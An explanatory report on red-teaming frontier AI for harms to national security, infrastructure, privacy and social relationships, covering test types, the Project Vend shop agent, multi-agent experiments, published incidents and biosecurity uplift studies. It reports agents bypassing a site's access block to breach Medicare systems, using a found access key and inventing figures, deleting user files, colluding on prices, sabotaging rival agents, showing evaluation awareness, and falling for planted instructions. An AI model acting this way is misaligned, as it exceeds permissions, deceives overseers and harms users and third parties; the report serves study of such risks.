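# Red-teaming powerful AI for risks to national security, infrastructure, privacy and social relationships

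## What does it mean to red-team a model for harm to society?

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm, under controlled conditions, so that its makers can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. AI companies and governments now red-team the most capable AI models. Most of this work tests for harm that a single user could do or suffer. A smaller and newer part tests for harm to whole societies through damage to national security, critical infrastructure such as energy and transport, privacy, and relationships between people.

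The "red" in red-teaming comes from a tabletop war game that Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed for the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation, an American think tank whose Cold War simulations had a red team play the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified computer systems, and the method later became common in computer security. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

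AI red-teaming has to cover a wider range of harms than traditional red-teaming. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) treat it as a branch of computer-security red-teaming, but they note that a traditional red team focuses mainly on harm to an organisation's money and reputation. AI systems can also damage people's mental health or help someone build a weapon. A red team that studies such harms needs psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists as well as programmers. Many teams have not yet made that shift, and Majumdar and colleagues complain that most of them still probe the model and overlook the people and systems around it.

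### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey with over 100 expert contributors, uses "frontier" in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include agents and robots that run on such models.

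Abilities that only a few companies control soon spread to *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier.

An *agent* is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction. For example, an agent might search for flights, compare them and pay for one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red-teaming a language model, which tries to draw out harmful text, from red-teaming an agent, which tries to draw out harmful actions. An agent may reply politely while it sends confidential data to a stranger through one of its tools, so a red team that checked only its replies would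 miss the leak.

Four kinds of test come up again and again in this field.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do at its best. In early 2026 AISI tested seven language models on two cyber ranges, which are isolated networks that imitate real ones, to measure how well each could carry out a long attack. When AISI raised the limit on how much computing power agents could use during a test, their measured capability changed, so a tester who sets a low limit can underrate a model.

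A *propensity test* measures what a model tends to do when nobody steers it towards harm. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such tests work only if the model behaves as it would outside them, which Claude 4.6 may not have done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Apollo Research, an outside tester, which found so much evaluation awareness (signs that the model recognised a test) that Apollo did not consider its own results reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

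A *safeguard test* checks whether a model's protections stop people from misusing it. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes a test in which researchers wrote requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and others with possible innocent uses. They reworded the requests to make a large set, gave them to several models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial help suggests weak protections. The early version was narrow because it used only text and allowed one request at a time, whereas real criminals can rephrase and try again.

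An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources such as web search. AISI planned one in which unskilled people attempt hacking tasks, some with AI models and others with the internet alone. The comparison group is essential because a chatbot's alarming answer adds little danger if a search engine gives the same answer in a minute.

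The right test depends on the risk. A bank worried about AI-assisted fraud needs to know how well the safeguards on other companies' models hold up. If the same bank is about to let an agent make payments, it needs to know the agent's propensities. Safeguard tests are much less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away.

### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019, most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, for instance faking a video to disrupt an election. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division considers only the last step before the harm. It focuses attention on one person, such as a criminal to deter or an engineer who should have been more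 careful, and misses harm that would have happened whoever was in that person's position.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the missing perspective structural. *Structural harm* arises from how a technology changes incentives and dependence across society, rather than from a single attacker or malfunction. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody had to misuse them. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

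Two of their AI examples concern national security and privacy. Better data analysis might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The other state could then fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Similarly, if AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell, people may lose privacy without any single leak or crime.

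Structural pressures also affect the people who build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The case counts as an accident, but better engineering alone would not have removed its cause. Because the three categories overlap, they are more useful as questions to ask about any one harm than as a way to sort incidents. Who might intend the harm, what might malfunction, and what pressures would remain if everyone involved behaved well?

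Bengio and colleagues use a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act instead defines "systemic risk" in terms of models' high-impact capabilities, so "structural harm" is the less confusing term. The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report is narrower than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out privacy, among other subjects.

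The structural category is harder to red-team than the others. A red team can play an attacker or look for inputs that make a system malfunction, but it has no obvious role when the harm comes from millions of people and firms each making a reasonable choice.

### Three levels of assessment

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes assessing AI at three levels: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The proposal is based on a lesson from safety engineering that when people and software interact freely, checking each component separately does not establish that the whole is safe.

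The worked example is misinformation. At the first level, researchers examine the model alone and measure how often it produces false statements. The second level needs studies of people using the system, because whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether a label marks the text as synthetic. The third level concerns wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, which depend on things outside the product, including whether a society has fact-checkers and institutions that people believe.

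Each level calls for different methods. Fixed question sets and most red-teaming belong to the first level. The second level calls for experiments with human participants, sometimes long ones, because an effect such as growing isolation may appear only after frequent use. Uplift studies also belong to this level. At the third level, researchers use economic data, adoption records and forecasts, and may find effects that are too small to notice in any one conversation but large across a population. Some third-level work doesn't examine a model. For example, the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) adapts methods from resilience analysis to assess how vulnerable a society is to advanced AI and how well it could cope.

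Researchers can work on all the levels at once rather than in order, and the levels overlap. For example, a red-teaming exercise measures a model's capability, but if researchers also record how much trouble the tester had getting harmful output, they learn something about human interaction.

The first level has received most of the attention. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023, and found that few were at the upper two levels. Three-quarters of the evaluations targeted text output. That count is now three years old and was never complete. Since then, AISI has run laboratory studies of how AI systems influence their users and has set up a team to follow how businesses and individuals adopt AI. The third level remains difficult because many of the effects appear only after a product is in wide use,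 which more funding would not change.

### Where the four areas come from

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team works mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In 2026 the company advertised a new post on the team. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* lists five fields in which powerful models may have major implications: national security, running a business, power and privacy, infrastructure, and social relationships. The person hired will work less on acute catastrophes than the rest of the team does, and more on risks from the growing integration of models into the economy and social life. Sample projects include a benchmark of a model's national security capabilities, a study of an AI-run business, and red-teaming of models without safeguards to see how well they could serve as tools of control.

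This is a job advertisement, so it gives no reasons for choosing these fields over others, and its list ends with "and more", but it is a useful starting point. Four of the fields (national security, infrastructure, privacy and social relationships) are parts of society that could be harmed. Running a business is better understood as one way harm could reach them, because it puts agents in charge of money, suppliers and staff. Pairing power with privacy also makes sense, since anyone who can easily watch a population gains some power over it.

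By May 2026, Anthropic had put its Frontier Red Team into the Anthropic Institute, together with its societal impacts and economic research teams. That month, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) set out a broader list of four research areas: economic diffusion (who adopts AI and who gains from it), threats and resilience, AI systems in the wild, and AI-driven research and development. Under these headings, the institute asks whether AI will make surveillance cheaper or more effective, whether AI in military command and control favours the attacker, and how to detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer to AI judgement.

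The British government had chosen its own priorities a year earlier. In July 2025 AISI introduced the approach of its Societal Resilience team, which studies risks from the way people and organisations deploy AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* names four priorities:

- critical overreliance, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications depend too heavily on AI for important decisions
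- emotional dependence on human-like systems, especially among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and crime
- financial instability, if many interconnected AI agents trade in the same markets.

All three lists start from the spread of AI through society and include economic concerns. Both organisations worry about reliance on AI, but AISI's first concern is reliance by the people who run a power grid, while the Anthropic Institute's is its effect on how the public reasons.

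Both of Anthropic's lists include national security and surveillance, which are missing from the Societal Resilience team's four priorities. For security, the gap is mostly a division of labour, since other AISI teams study cyberattacks and dangerous science. But none of the six risk areas in AISI's 2025 research agenda is about surveillance. Emotional dependence is a named priority for AISI and fits under "social relationships" in the job advertisement, but the Anthropic Institute's agenda has no question about companionship or attachment to chatbots. Only the Institute's agenda includes AI that speeds up AI research.

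Some of this reflects how each organisation chose which harms to study. AISI picked serious harms that current or near-term systems could cause and that it thought it could track and reduce. The last condition probably favours fraud, which leaves victims and records, over a slow shift of power towards whoever owns surveillance cameras. Anthropic can use its internal information as a frontier developer, but it is also studying the effects of its own products.

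None of the four areas has a single cause, so none has a single suitable test.

| Area | Harm feared | Who or what causes it | Kind of test that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | A hostile state or armed group gains new means of attack; a crisis escalates because governments trust or fear AI | Misuse by attackers; errors in military systems; pressure to act before a rival does | Capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies for misuse; simulated crises for military and government use |
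| Critical infrastructure | Power, water, communications or payments fail | Attackers who use agents; faulty AI outputs; operators who can no longer manage without AI | Attacks on cyber ranges that include industrial controllers; studies of how operators respond when the AI is wrong |
| Privacy | A model reveals personal data or identifies the person behind nameless data; cheap surveillance gives a government or movement control over people | Leaks from models; people who use models to snoop; the falling cost of watching everyone | Attempts to extract or infer personal data; capability tests of models without safeguards; monitoring of real use |
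| Social relationships | People come to depend emotionally on chatbots, withdraw from others or follow flattering bad advice | Models that tend to agree with their users; products that reward long use; people who use chatbots to manipulate | Propensity tests for flattery; long experiments with users; population surveys |

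## What goes wrong when AI agents run businesses and handle money?

An agent can do damage only through the tools it has. An agent that can read a company's accounts might leak them, and if it can also make payments, it might lose the company's money. As firms connect agents to more of their systems, the same kinds of mistake and misuse could affect defence suppliers, power companies, personal records and customers, increasing the risks to national security, infrastructure, privacy and social relationships.

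### What agents' tools let them do

Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that gives any compatible agent access to, for example, a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. Developers publish many of these servers openly, so researchers can count them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers in February 2026, up from about 4,900 tools in January 2025.

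Stein used a language model to sort each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools let an agent read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools help it plan or calculate. Action tools change something outside the agent, as when they edit a file, send an email, move money or steer a drone. Fourteen experts then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

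Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, though they make up only 36% of published tools. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to oversee because an agent with a browser can download a file it needs or malware, whereas a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has one obvious use.

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so most of this activity is still far from running a company. But Stein counted 1,578 servers that could make payments in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

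AISI had already looked at finance in more detail. For the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers sorted over 1,000 finance-focused servers into five levels of autonomy:

1. reading a trusted source, such as stock prices
2. reading and analysing without restriction, for instance to research a merger
3. enabling transactions, for instance by managing logins
4. carrying out transactions within limits, such as cryptocurrency transfers
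5. acting without restriction, for instance by operating a computer.

The share of new servers in the top two levels grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the last month. The researchers used public listings and did not check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

Public listings give an incomplete picture of what agents do. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. Because the figures cover whole servers, Stein also had to assume that each installation used every tool on the server. The listings omit tools that companies build for themselves, so a bank's in-house payment agent would not appear. The data also don't show whether an agent with a browser read the news or bought shares. The shift towards action is probably real, since it also appears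 among servers from registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%. But the figures don't establish that 65% of what agents do is action, and they may mainly show what developers are trying out.

### An agent runs a shop

Tool counts don't measure how well an agent would manage a business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested this with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. For about a month, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces some of the agent's instructions, under which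 it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some items away. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

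The agent did not reliably learn from these mistakes. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

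Employees also tried to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, but the agent refused. A test of these safeguards would not have revealed any of the failures that lost the shop money.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 in its second phase. The agent now had customer records, a browser, and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before ordering, but still needed a human to make purchases. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

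Anthropic thinks making the agent follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. The agent had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led it to quote higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. A second agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, also did fairly well.

Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic appointed another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and control spending. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite the manager. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that one copy of a model can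 supervise another.

By then the agents were better at ordinary trade, but people could still talk them into things:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.
- After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage.
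- An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole group of colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper believed this, got confused about what the vote was for, and announced that a member of staff had won the job.

Anthropic blames much of this on training models to be helpful, which made the agents deal with customers as a friend would. It later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the same kind of test, and they also found ways to get things for free.

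Project Vend is better evidence of how an agent can fail than of how often agents fail or what fixes the problems. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. The customers were also unusual because many were trying to make the agent misbehave. The models are now more than a year old, so a current one might well avoid the pricing errors.

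### When agents deal with other agents

An AI shopkeeper that people can fool is a problem for its owner, but other problems appear only when many agents interact. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies these in a simulated market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The customer's agent had to find businesses, question their agents, and pay for one of the offers.

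The researchers scored each purchase as *V* × *F* − *P*. Here *V* is what the complete order was worth to the customer, which they set at twice its average price, and *P* is the price paid. *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that bought a cheap meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating its customer wanted would therefore score below zero.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. When agents had to search for themselves, they did worse with longer lists of results. In the restaurant market, going from three results to 100 cut the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

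The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although the advantage was smaller in their mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking an acceptable offer quickly is reasonable for one busy customer, but if every agent does it, a business gains more by answering faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices. This is a small example of structural harm, because no agent has broken a rule.

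Some businesses in the experiment also cheated by using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable, and planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the business that planted them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they traded in an artificial market where nobody learned from past purchases, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. The differences between models matter more, since people in a real market will use weak agents as well as strong ones.

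Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers newer models and compares agents working alone and in groups more clearly. In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these pointed to the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The agents could reason well enough, but in groups they failed to share what they knew or to give it enough weight once a consensus had formed, which testing them individually would not have revealed.

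Agents can also fail together because they are too similar. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. This is often harmless, as when 18 of 30 agents picked an identical name for their part of a software project. But in another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only so many jobs, and they had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would only have been a nuisance, but together they made the system nearly useless. Banks could face a more serious version of this problem if many trading agents relied on the same model.

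Sometimes each agent does its job well and the result harms other people. Anthropic put three to eight seller agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, so a regulator who looked only for secret messages would find nothing.

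Conflicting instructions can be just as damaging. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, shut down rival programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. The Mythos models still often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

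Anthropic ran these experiments on copies of its own models, often in situations likely to cause trouble. Agents in a real market will come from several companies and have different histories, so they should be less alike. In March 2026 Stein still described structural harm from agents as mostly theoretical. The experiments show that it can happen, and safety tests rarely cover it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* criticises current evaluations for not measuring what groups of agents can do or tend to do.

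### Incidents in the real world

Some agents have already harmed their users. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports that the model deleted people's files and whole working databases without their consent. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, so it is good evidence that the deletions happened but not of their scale.

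By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had also published 19 cases of misbehaviour that it found itself, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them critical. Many of the published cases arose outside customers' use of its products. The six from September largely emerged during development and testing (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*). In one of these, a model that needed earnings figures for a Californian county found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made some up and presented them as real.

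The Medicare breach also began in an internal test. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on public spending on medicine when an Australian government website blocked its access to some of the data. The agent bypassed the restriction and got into the systems behind a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent wrote files to an internal server. IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* adds that it saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

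OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the health portal on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's own systems had missed the breach. No attacker was involved, and the agent was doing ordinary research. A company that gives an agent web access for market research could cause the same kind of breach.

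Cases like these show that a behaviour is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how common it is. Estimating that would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted, how much of their misbehaviour OpenAI noticed, and how it chose which cases to publish. OpenAI cautions that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

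When choosing which cases to publish, OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to findings that challenge its assumptions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This is sensible if the aim is to help other developers, but a common failure may appear no more often than a rare one. The published total is also a minimum, because OpenAI left out at least one case, in which its agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* recounts that outside researchers revealed the case, and OpenAI then explained that it resembled others it had already shared.

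Detection is uneven too. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old activity for misbehaviour. But when its models broke into the AI start-up Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI learned of it only because Hugging Face got in touch. A rise in published cases next year could mean that agents are behaving worse, that there are more of them, or that OpenAI is searching harder.

Counting published cases is also an unreliable way to compare companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of misbehaviour, includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. That ratio reflects how much detail each company had published. It should not be read as a ranking of their models, because a company that disclosed nothing would have no cases and so would look best.

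Calculating how often agents go wrong requires a count of all their runs, including those without problems. OpenAI has something close to this for its own coding agents, an automated monitor that AI News says reviews tens of millions of runs. The monitor's flags can be counted, but it will miss misbehaviour it does not recognise, and programmers inside an AI company are not typical users. Outsiders would also need the underlying records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. In the Medicare case, the public accounts from September did not explain how the agent got in.

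## How are models tested for the help they would give a hostile state or armed group?

The agents that ran shops and traded in markets caused trouble without being asked to, whereas a hostile state or armed group would use a model to cause harm deliberately. Testers therefore have to work out how much difference a model makes to someone who already means harm. It makes a difference only if four conditions hold: the model has dangerous information, it reveals that information when asked, the user can act on it, and the user could not have managed without it.

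No single test covers all four. Exam-style questions measure a model's knowledge, safeguard tests measure whether it will give that knowledge to users, and uplift studies measure what people can do with the model that they could not do with a search engine. The fullest evidence comes from biology, with some from chemistry. Tests of attacks on computer networks need fewer human participants, because an AI agent can attempt the whole attack itself.

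### What models know

The AI Security Institute wrote two private sets of over 280 questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the human score in biology in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 1.6 times as high.

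Questions about failed experiments are probably more revealing, because someone working from a published recipe will eventually get stuck. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has 322 such questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

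Companies used to cite poor scores on such tests as evidence that a model was safe to release. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that they can no longer do this because models now beat experts on most of the tests. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. But a high score shows only that a model might give such help.

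### Whether people can use the answers

In early uplift trials by Anthropic, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one unusually able participant could shift the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial by July 2025.

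AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for producing a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet.

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, not by the number of attempts. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. If 20 of every 100 people with the internet alone wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18 for people with the model, or about 54 successes in 100. If only 2 in 100 had succeeded with the internet alone, the same ratio would mean about 9 in 100 with the model. We can therefore tell from the ratio that the model helped, but not how many novices could do the task. AISI's interval of 2.8 to 7.9 is the range of ratios that fit its data reasonably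 well. A ratio of 1 would mean the model made no difference, and the whole interval is well above that, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found a large effect when they gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with a model still got most answers wrong. The ratio of those two rates is 3.4, a little below the paper's estimate.

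The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Some of the novices' errors must therefore have come from how they used the models, and practice or better software could remove those errors.

Neither study involved laboratory work, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

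Models did help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without one. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the other group got that far. An analysis they added afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model made success less likely, to 2.62.

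So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one AISI found on paper.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. As models improve, they can correct bad advice more easily than they can teach someone to handle cells.

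In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the result. The forecast was that 27% of novices with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks, which overestimated both the novices' ability and how much the models would help.

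In AISI's internal studies, by contrast, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and did not find it. AISI's report gives no figures for its studies, so the larger published trial deserves more weight for now, at least for models of its time.

The trial's results are already dated, because four new frontier models came out while it was running. According to METR's account, written by one of the trial's senior authors, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He suggests running trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper question-based tests that companies can repeat for each new model.

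Novice trials are also better evidence about a small armed group than about a state, which can hire trained biologists. In April 2026 Anthropic published two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview that included biologists. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's report, says that in one trial participants averaged 4.3 critical errors in a virology protocol with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, on planning a catastrophic attack, graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and seemed likely to work.

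Anthropic uses a higher danger threshold for help to experts than for help to novices. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the same report, says a model would have to perform like a world-leading specialist to cross the expert threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross it, because the model tended to make plans too complicated and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones. Newer models have since come out, and these trials tested planning on paper, so it is still largely unknown how much a model would help a skilled team in the lab.

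Researchers once expected these two dangers to come from different kinds of AI. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by helping novices, and specialised biological models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents blur this division because they can modify or build specialised models for their users. A trial that gives people only a chatbot would not test for this kind of help.

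### Whether a model will help

Experts who red-team chatbots for AI companies have been alarmed by how readily some of them give dangerous information. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes a test by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. A chatbot told him how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and pointed out a weakness in a transit system. It also gave steps he hadn't asked about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers contain public information and do not enable real harm. A conversation with one expert can't settle whether they are right about uplift, but Relman's test does show that the safeguards failed.

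Knight, Deshpande and colleagues built FORTRESS so that researchers could compare models on the same requests. It has 1,010 prompts, written by experienced red-teamers, in three domains: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, and criminal or financial activity. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. For example, one prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a famous crime, and its counterpart might ask for a history of that crime.

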